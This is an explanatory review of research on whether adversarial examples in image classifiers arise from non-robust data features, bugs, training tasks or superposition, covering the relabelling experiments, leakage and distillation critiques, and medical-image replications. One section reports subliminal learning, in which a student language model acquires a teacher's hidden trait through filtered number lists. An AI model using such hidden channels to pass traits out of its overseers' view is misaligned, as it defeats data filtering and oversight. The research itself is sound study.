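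Theories that treated adversarial examples as accidents of one network had trouble explaining why attacks transfer between networks. If non-robust features are in the data, networks trained separately on similar pictures will pick up many of the same fragile patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns in one network will often work on the others.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that architectures (network designs) that are better at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should also be easier to fool with attacks built on a ResNet-50.

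To test the prediction, the researchers trained five architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, and measured their accuracy on the original test pictures. They then measured how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The accuracies ranged from roughly 25% to 50%, and the transfer rates from roughly 60% to 100%. Architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the fixed-target set were also fooled more often. The pattern remained when the researchers counted a transfer as successful only if the second network gave the specific wrong answer the attack was designed to produce.

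One strength of this test is that the two measurements come from different networks trained on different data. But a correlation across five points is weak evidence, and one point is the ResNet-50 design, which we would expect to do well on both measures. Similar designs might also share quirks unrelated to the data. Engstrom and colleagues later added a point from Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which he had built not to transfer. New networks trained on these examples learned almost nothing about the true categories, which fits the trend.

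### What the paper concluded and what it did not claim

Ilyas and colleagues' central claim is that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". On this view, the network has not malfunctioned, and some of the patterns it uses count as fragile only because people chose a measure of similarity under which a tiny change can reverse them. They therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They add that if a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation that shows only recognisable patterns will leave out part of the reason for its answer. They conclude that making networks robust and interpretable requires building human preferences about features into training.

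The paper's title and central claim together seem to cover every adversarial example, and Nakkiran wrote that many readers had understood the claim that way. But a footnote in the paper allowed for other causes, and in August 2019 Engstrom and colleagues published a reply that stated two "non-claims".

The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" was not meant to rule out bugs. A network might, for instance, put a large weight on a pattern that has no connection with the categories in natural photographs. An attacker could then change the network's answer by altering that pattern. A new network trained on the resulting pictures would learn the same useless pattern and fail on the original test set. The new networks in the experiments did not fail, so standard attacks must change at least some features that predict the label, though they may exploit bugs too. The paper's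 claim is that fixing every bug would not end the problem, because the useful but fragile features would remain.

They claim that the data play a part in producing adversarial examples, not that the data are the only cause. A dataset may contain a fragile, predictive pattern that only some architectures can learn. They cite the robustified set as evidence for the role of the data, because it shows that standard ingredients of training, such as the ResNet design or the usual optimisation method, do not produce the same fragility on every dataset.

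The narrower version fits the experiments much better than the slogan. The fixed-target result shows that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks can learn them. It does not show what share of adversarial examples depends on them. Critics have since offered rival explanations based on leakage, the second network copying the first, and adversarial examples with no learnable features.

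### The same experiment on medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain everyday photographs, so the result might have been specific to such pictures. Mouton and colleagues tested this in 2026 on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for research: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT scans of organs) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound).

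They used the random-target construction with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and started only from pictures that the first network had classified correctly. They scored the new networks by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that common diagnoses don't dominate. In all five collections, the networks trained on relabelled images scored well above chance on the original test images. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

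The researchers also trained networks adversarially, to see how well a classifier does when it relies mainly on robust features. Accuracy was 2 to 12 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. On the retinal scans, for example, it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%. Mouton and colleagues take this as a sign that non-robust features contribute substantially to ordinary accuracy. That seems likely, although adversarial training could also lower accuracy in other ways.

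On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks outperformed the ordinarily trained ones by 8 to 33 points in four of the five collections, all but the chest X-rays. The gap was widest on the retinal scans, where the adversarially trained network scored 60.90% and the ordinarily trained one 27.72%. In those four collections, networks trained only on non-robust features fell almost to chance. Using these features might therefore improve accuracy at a hospital whose scanner matches the training data but reduce it by far more at one with noisier images.

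Doubling the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern. The study did not include a fixed-target set, so some of the accuracy of the networks trained on relabelled images could come from leakage. It also used only one network design, on images of 32 by 32 pixels, which are too small to show much of the detail a radiologist would look for.

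## Leakage, distillation and bugs as rival readings of the result

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with the team's replies. Three challenged the paper's account of adversarial examples. One concerned leakage, in which the attack adds faint traces of visible features to the pictures. If leakage explained all of the new networks' accuracy, the experiments would give no evidence that non-robust features are useful. Another argued that the new networks were copying the old one (distillation), and the third argued that many adversarial examples are bugs. Distillation and bugs can both be real even if the paper's main claim is true, but they change what we can infer from the experiments.

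### Leakage of robust features

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the team, explain leakage with a simple case. Suppose a feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1, so it is robust. If we label the pictures at random, the feature's average correlation with the labels is zero, but an attack that moves each value 0.1 towards its new label raises it to 0.1. This correlation is weak, but a classifier that learned to use the feature would get every ordinary cat and dog right.

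With fixed targets, the same attack leaves the feature's average agreement with the new labels at −0.9, so a classifier that used the feature would learn it with its sign reversed.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten features, one per category, from a linear classifier trained to resist attacks. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate the effect of the worst possible change exactly instead of relying on an attack to find it. For at least 80% of test pictures, no change with an L2 size of up to 0.25 altered that classifier's answer. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary pictures.

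The classifier trained on the random-target set scored 23.5%, well above the 10% that guessing would give. The one trained on the fixed-target set scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

Goh gives the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% seems to be a slip. Ilyas and colleagues' 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet, and their random-target network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Measured from the 10% baseline, Goh's ten features recover 13.5 of that network's 53.3 points, or about a quarter, so leakage matters somewhat more than his comparison suggests.

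Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, because robust features from a deep network might recover more accuracy. But his test shows only that robust features could supply this much accuracy, not that the original network used them. He also certified the features at only half the 0.5 budget used to build the relabelled sets, so some might not be robust at the full budget.

Goh found no sign of leakage in the fixed-target set and considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for building the set.

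### Distillation from the first network

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that Ilyas and colleagues had done this indirectly. They used a trained network to determine how to alter each picture, so the altered pictures carry information about that network.

Wallace showed that a student can learn from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained only on those pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the original test set.

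The training pictures don't have to show the right kind of object. Wallace trained a network to read MNIST digits, then used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. The labels, such as "8" for a dress, made no sense to a person. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy. Rescaling the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST raised the accuracy to 94.5%.

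Engstrom and colleagues replied that a student network trained this way is still learning from features. A mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on that mistake learns that green suggests frogs, which is true often enough to help on the test set. They added that ordinary training could also count as distillation from the people who labelled the pictures.

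The two accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Wallace explains how information about the categories reached the student, and Ilyas and colleagues explain what that information was. A student that copies useless patterns will do badly on new photographs, so the student's success shows that the teacher had learned something useful. But a useful pattern can be plainly visible, as a green background is, and Wallace's results don't show whether the copied patterns were fragile. The evidence for fragility comes from the small limit on how much each image could be changed and from the misleading visible features in the fixed-target set.

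Wallace also gave an example in which the data had no useful pattern to learn. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to classify them all correctly. He then moved the points just far enough to change the network's answers, labelled them with those wrong answers, and trained a second network on the result. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Because the original labels were random, it could only have learned the first network's accidental boundary.

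This raises the possibility that any large enough set of a network's outputs could be used to reconstruct it. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that this applies to deep networks, because a few points can determine a simple boundary, but a deep network can fit arbitrary labels on more pictures than the training set contains. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. They also cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, described below. The labels on these examples match the first network's outputs, but training a second network on them does not recover the first network's boundary.

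### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the mathematics for a network with one hidden layer and two categories. They assume that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two is close to zero. (The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is a rough measure of similarity.) After long enough training, the network's answer for an input z has the same sign as

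$$F(z)=\sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

Here xₙ is a training picture, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1), λₙ is a positive weight, and the angle brackets mean the inner product. In effect, the network compares z with every training picture and takes a weighted vote.

The most effective attack on this vote, for a target label t and an L2 budget ε, adds

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

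The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training pictures, with one category added and the other subtracted. A single perturbation can therefore carry information about every training picture, even though it looks like noise to a person.

Now suppose we add such a perturbation to each picture, label the result with its target tₙ, and train a new network. If the altered pictures are still nearly orthogonal, its answer has the same sign as

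$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{visible content}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}}_{\text{perturbations}}$$

The perturbation term is the old network's vote multiplied by a positive number. If the targets are random, the contributions to the visible-content term tend to cancel. For a test picture slightly similar to many of the N training pictures, the visible-content term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of values in a picture, while the perturbation term is of order d/√N. With enough training pictures, the perturbation term dominates and the new network classifies the test picture as the old one did. The main exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest.

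This explains the random-target result convincingly, but the fixed-target result less well. With two categories, a fixed target is always the wrong label, so the visible-content term counts against F. To handle that case, Kumano and colleagues assume that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to show. Their theory doesn't otherwise distinguish robust from non-robust perturbations. It also requires the budget to shrink as the training set grows, but the budgets used in practice don't.

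A second paper by the same researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the orthogonality requirement and allows any data distribution and any budget, but it requires a network so wide that its parameters hardly move during training. The theorem guarantees agreement between the old and new networks only on inputs where two calculated scores, one for each network, have the same sign and are far enough from zero. It does not establish whether most photographs meet these conditions.

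The first of these papers also tested perturbations added to random noise, so that the new network was trained without any real pictures. Networks trained this way scored 28% to 33% on MNIST digits, depending on the type of perturbation, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. On an artificial dataset of random points with random labels, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise inputs recovered the original labels with 99% accuracy. As in Wallace's square, those labels followed no real pattern. Perturbations can evidently carry whatever the first network learned, including arbitrary associations, so the new network's accuracy on new photographs is the essential evidence that some of it was useful.

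### Subliminal learning in language models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models and called it subliminal learning. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, train a student model on its answers, and ask the student about topics related to the trait. The student can acquire the trait even after researchers remove every explicit reference to it from the data.

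Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small digit classifier. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the teacher has extra outputs that are not used to classify digits. The student is trained only to match these extra outputs on random noise, yet it can then classify digits.

A shared starting point helps to explain this. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move it away from the teacher and will nearly always bring it closer. In their experiments, models that started from different parameters did not pass on traits through number lists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that students built on one model, Qwen, and trained on numbers from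 a different model, OLMo, named the teacher's favourite animal no more often than Qwen did without that training.

Later work found that transfer can occur when teacher and student don't have the same starting parameters, but the effect is usually tiny. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists using small language models called Pythia. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

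The gap depends on how much of the teacher's output the student sees. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that transfer is expected when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, and surprising only when the student sees just the chosen words or numbers. When Tang and colleagues trained students on full probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

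Brockers and colleagues identified which parts of the student and teacher digit classifiers have to match. Randomizing the student's hidden layers weakened the transfer but did not stop it, provided there were enough extra outputs. Randomizing the layer that turns internal signals into digit labels reduced the student's accuracy to chance. Training on the noise does not change that layer, so it must already fit what the student learns.

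The students in the image experiments had no such head start. Ilyas and colleagues trained them from scratch, some with a different architecture from the teacher's, and each one learned from the target labels how to connect its internal signals to the categories. This supports the team's reply to Wallace that the students could not simply have copied the teacher's parameters. Subliminal learning is also a poor guide to how useful the transferred patterns are, because a fondness for cats has nothing to do with the content of number lists, whereas the image students had to classify real photographs correctly.

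### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran tried to build adversarial examples that contained no useful features. He expected standard attacks to add some real features incidentally. Photographs of planes often have blue backgrounds, for example, so an attack that pushes a photograph of a dog towards the label "plane" may well make it slightly bluer, and other networks would respond to the blue too.

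To avoid such shared features, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting points and added them to the attack's objective. For a target network f, a true label y and a target label t, the attack looks for a picture x within the budget that minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

He calls this the disentangled loss. The left-hand term rewards changes that make f give the wrong answer. The right-hand term, averaged over the ten other networks, rewards changes that leave their answers correct. A blue tint would lower one term but raise the other, so the attack favours changes that affect only f.

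He then tested these examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The table compares them with examples from ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). The last two columns show how a new network, trained on the examples with their target labels, scored on ordinary test pictures.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
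|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, disentangled | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, disentangled | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The disentangled examples almost always fool the network they target but rarely fool another. A network trained on these mislabelled pictures learns what a person would learn from them, such as calling dogs "frogs". Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features but that bugs are also abundant. He also built a toy dataset of black and white squares in which fitting wrong labels is enough to make a network fragile.

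The 2.5% is hard to interpret because the disentangled loss does more than leave out features of the target category. It also rewards the ten other networks for the correct answer, which can strengthen features of the true category. A dog labelled "frog" may therefore contain extra evidence of a dog, which would push a student further towards the shifted labels. The random-target version is a cleaner test, since the true category has little connection with the assigned label. Crawford and colleagues ran it in 2026, and their student scored 11.3%, against 62.0% with ordinary PGD. Guessing would score about 10%, so the disentangled examples seem to contain almost nothing useful about their targets.

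Nakkiran's L2 budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so his L2 results don't show that bugs are common at the smaller budget.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist but expect useful non-robust features to remain once the bugs are fixed. They also argue that PGD must add more than a trace of these features, because their fixed-target network relied on them more than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's L-infinity version with ordinary PGD weakens this argument because it had the opposite result.

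"Feature" and "bug" are competing explanations of a single adversarial example, though one example can involve some of each. As explanations of adversarial examples in general, they conflict only if someone claims that one covers every case. Nakkiran's results and the fixed-target experiment together show that neither does.

### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues estimated the proportions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points and averaged the four networks' outputs. This average should change if an attack changes real features of the data, but stay almost the same if the attack exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

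They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and f̃ for the averaged output, the score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average distance between ordinary pictures from the two categories involved. A score near 0 indicates a bug. A score of 1 means that, for the other networks, the original and altered pictures are as far apart as pictures of, say, a real dog and a real frog.

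The next table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 100-step L-infinity attacks. The percentages of low scores cover only successful attacks. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Scores below 0.01 | Scores below 0.10 | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Scores below 0.10, SAM |
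|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, between a quarter and two thirds of successful attacks on the ordinary network look like bugs, depending on where we set the threshold. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost none do. Crawford and colleagues found a similar decline on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

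The near-zero figure at 8/255 applies only to PGD, since Nakkiran's method found bugs for almost every picture at the same budget. An attack with a larger budget than it needs may keep changing features long after a smaller change would have fooled the network. The score also counts anything that transfers between networks of the same design as a feature of the data, even a weakness common to all ResNet-50s.

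A separate check suggests that the score distinguishes two kinds of example. During training, the networks had learned to ignore random crops, flips, small rotations and slight colour changes. When Crawford and colleagues applied these changes to ordinary PGD examples made with a budget of 16/255, 95.1% still produced the target answer. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct answer.

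The SAM results come close to a direct test of fixing the bugs. At a budget of 1/255, SAM cut the share of scores below 0.10 by more than half and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the features harder to change. The average L-infinity change needed to alter them was about 3.3/255 with or without SAM, compared with about 13/255 for an adversarially trained network. By a budget of 5/255, SAM gave no protection. Engstrom and colleagues had predicted this result in 2019, at least for this way of removing bugs.

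Bugs also do not explain why networks trained on the robustified set are less robust than adversarially trained ones. When Crawford and colleagues attacked a network trained on that set at 8/255, about 90% of the successful attacks scored 0.10 or higher, which points to features rather than to bugs that robustifying left behind. The network had apparently learned fragile features from pictures meant to exclude them. The researchers conclude that the features depend on how a network processes the pictures as well as on the dataset.

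## Whether non-robust features come from the data, the training task or the network

If fragile features depend partly on how a network processes pictures, as Crawford and colleagues concluded, the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed three sources:

- **The data.** Photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the category, and networks learn them because they help.
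- **The training task.** Networks trained to predict labels pick up these patterns, but networks trained to do something else with the same photographs mostly would not.
- **The network.** A network stores more features than it has room to keep apart, so small pushes on many of them can disturb the one that decides the answer.

Non-robust features could come from the data, the training task and the network together, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that the data were the only cause. But the three explanations imply different results if we change only the pictures, only the task or only the network.

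### Fragile patterns inside visible ones

The main evidence for the data explanation is the relabelling result, which Mouton and colleagues repeated on five kinds of medical image. The result shows that fragile patterns predict the category, but it doesn't show what those patterns are.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* considers two possible explanations for fragile patterns. A pattern might be a coincidence in the dataset, unrelated to the object. Or it might be a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The piece is unrecognizable on its own, and a tiny change can erase it, but it is still part of the dog. The paper calls such patterns "entangled" with robust features.

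To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, the researchers trained networks on random-target and fixed-target sets, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then evaluated the networks on robustified test pictures, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the networks should do no better than guessing.

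| Training set | Ordinary test pictures | Robustified test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random-target | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed-target | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9, random-target | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed-target | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover four versions of the robustified pictures, made with networks adversarially trained at L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. The fixed-target rows are the stricter test because leakage can't explain their scores, which are barely above chance on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-9 scores look much better against the paper's baseline of 11.1%, but that baseline assumes the nine categories are about equally common.

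Robustified pictures may also not contain only robust features, since Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on them learned fragile ones. The editing may have left some fragile patterns behind, or robust features may be partly made of fragile ones, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Crawford and colleagues favour the second explanation. Either way, the experiment is decent evidence that some fragile features belong to the objects in the pictures, but weak evidence about how many do.

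The researchers also tested how widely networks share their features. A standard ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of test pictures correctly after the researchers edited them to match another standard network. The score rose to 79.9% when they instead matched the pictures to a network trained to resist very small changes (an L2 budget of 1/16). Separately trained networks therefore seem to share slightly sturdier features, while many of the most fragile ones are specific to one network. This counts against the simplest data explanation, that every network learns the same fragile patterns from the same photographs.

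### Ordinary photographs that mislead a standard network

If ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns, some of those patterns should point to the wrong category even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. They ran each unaltered photograph through a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and sorted the results.

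| Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network recognised are called "jammed". Across 17 adversarially trained networks of five designs, the share of jammed photographs ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

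To find out what had misled the standard network, the researchers filtered the finest detail out of the photographs. The network then got 31.8% of the jammed photographs right. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had recognised. With a stronger filter, it recognised only 23.7% of the photographs that it alone had recognised before. Fine detail thus seems to have hurt the network on some photographs and helped it on others.

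Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of a photograph that both networks recognised. The standard network repeated the jammed photograph's wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the detail misleads only when it lines up with the rest of its own picture. Small shifts can also remove the effect. After they trimmed 2% from the edges and resized the photographs, 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs no longer counted as jammed, but 873 others now did.

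These results are suggestive, but the way the groups were chosen explains some of them. The standard network starts with 0% accuracy on the jammed photographs and 100% on the photographs that it alone recognised, so any edit that changes its accuracy must raise it on the first group and lower it on the second. Any two networks of this accuracy will also disagree about many photographs, and the study doesn't report how often two standard networks do. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the 2,140 errors come from fragile features. The standard network's average confidence was 52% in its wrong answers on jammed photographs, against 66% in its right answers on photographs that it alone recognised, so many of the jammed ones may just have been close calls.

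Which photographs are jammed also depends heavily on the network. For two different designs, typically less than 15% of the photographs jammed for at least one were jammed for both. If the two groups were unrelated, they would overlap by about 2%, so some photographs may be hard for many networks. But most of the jammed photographs differ between designs, which suggests that jamming comes from the combination of photograph and network.

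All of this is consistent with the 2019 definition, under which a useful feature only has to predict the label on average. Such a feature can still cause a network to misclassify thousands of photographs.

### Training on the same features in four ways

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help whatever a network is trained to do. They compared four training methods:

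- Supervised training teaches a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning makes altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it. It trains the network to give copies of the same photograph similar outputs and different photographs different ones.
- Masked-image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to a photograph and trains the network to remove it.

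The researchers built two sets of pictures, one to hold robust features and the other non-robust ones, in the way Ilyas and colleagues had built the robustified set and its control. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, of which only supervised training uses labels. For the other three, they then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its internal outputs, using the set's labels.

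All tests used ordinary photographs. Relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary photographs. A feature set's overall score is its worst result across the four methods.

On CIFAR-10 the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. Under supervised training alone the two kinds look almost equally useful, with accuracies of 0.854 and 0.823 that Li and colleagues take from the 2019 paper. Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories, point the same way. With diffusion training, for example, the robust set scored 0.861 and the non-robust set 0.141. (The worst case reported there for non-robust features, 0.134, can't be right, because the table also gives 0.074 for contrastive learning.)

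Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. Those made for a supervised ResNet-50 fooled supervised networks of other designs but had much less effect on a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. In this test, the training method affected transfer more than the network's design did.

The separation between methods is not absolute, though. An attack on the contrastive loss with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. But when Li and colleagues simplified the attack so that it just pushed the network's internal outputs for a picture away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the labels of a supervised network reduced that network's accuracy to 0.8%.

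### Does being useful for one task only refute the 2019 claim?

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures so that a network learns to link it with a label.

The comparison with a planted mark does not hold for clean photographs. The mark predicts the label only in pictures that contain it, so a network that had learned nothing else would fail on clean ones. The networks trained on relabelled pictures classified clean photographs far better than chance, using patterns that nobody had planted there.

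The 2019 definition also does not depend on how a network is trained, so a feature that predicts the label is still useful even if a network trained to fill in missing patches never learns it. Refuting the claim would require showing that non-robust features do not predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but Li and colleagues' own supervised results show that they do.

The experiment also favored robust features. For the non-robust set, the researchers kept each picture within an L2 distance of 0.5 of an unrelated photograph, but they set no limit for the robust set. The methods without labels therefore trained on nearly normal photographs in which a barely visible change carried all the information about the assigned label. A network that fills in missing patches can do so almost as well if it ignores such a small change, and the linear classifier can't recover what the network has discarded.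 The low scores may show little more than that non-robust features are hard to see.

The 2019 explanation of transfer, that separate models learn similar non-robust features, now looks true mainly of models trained for the same task. Different tasks appear to produce different non-robust features. When Li and colleagues built a non-robust dataset from a contrastive network, starting from random noise, a new contrastive network trained on it reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%.

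Li and colleagues also questioned the robustified set. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to test a supervised network trained on it. The network kept 18.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% in the 2019 paper. It kept 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but a lower score is expected there because that budget allows an L2 change of up to about 0.87. Without the routine random flips, crops and colour changes during training, robust accuracy at the L2 budget was only 8.2%.

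Robustified data gave almost no protection with other training methods. On a robustified set made from a different network, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 was 3.5% for supervised training, 2.7% for masked-image modelling and 0.2% for contrastive learning. Li and colleagues infer that the data can't be the only source of fragility.

Crawford and colleagues interpret the same weakness differently. They think it shows that editing pictures is a poor way to make a network use robust features, but provides little evidence about whether robust features would protect a network that did use them. To check, they used a network trained on the robustified set to guide a second round of editing. The new pictures mostly looked like the arbitrary photographs they started from, as the control set's pictures do. This further suggests that the network had gone back to using fragile features.

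### Superposition and how small overlaps add up

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, which is a narrower sense of the word than the 2019 one. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, many of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

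Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length one. The layer's output is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, the network measures how far that sum extends along vⱼ:

$$\text{reading of } j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Two directions at right angles have an inner product of zero, so they do not interfere. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference is usually small, and the network can subtract a constant to cancel it.

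An attacker can make the interference large. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change any feature's strength by at most 0.2. Changing feature j directly raises its reading by 0.2. Raising the other 50 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, five times as much. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead.

As in the earlier pixel-average example, many small effects add up. But each pixel in that example carried real evidence about the label, while the 50 features here may be related to feature j only in that the network stores them in overlapping directions. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise to a person.

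### Changing superposition and robustness in both directions

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, using a toy network. Gorton and Lewis took the idea much further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They used a similar network, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to restore all 100. They could measure superposition exactly in this network, unlike in a real one.

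Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. A network stores few features if all of them are active in every input, because interference between them then adds a lot of error. It can store many more if they are rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then changed each input by 10% of the average input size, in the direction that most increased the network's error. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so a feature could only lower its partner's reading.

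In a test of the reverse direction, adversarially trained toy networks had less superposition than ordinary ones at the same level of feature activity, and their average interference was about half as large. They were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness probably depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real network. They also had no direct way to measure it, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as we would expect if those networks had less superposition.

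The lower error could also arise if the outputs vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not their features interfere less. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced interference.

They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated 126 on average and pictures attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351, which is consistent with an attack that changes many features at once. A one-step attack raised the average only to 128. One-step attacks can also fool ordinary networks, so an attack may not need to activate many extra features to succeed.

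### Which features adversarial training drops

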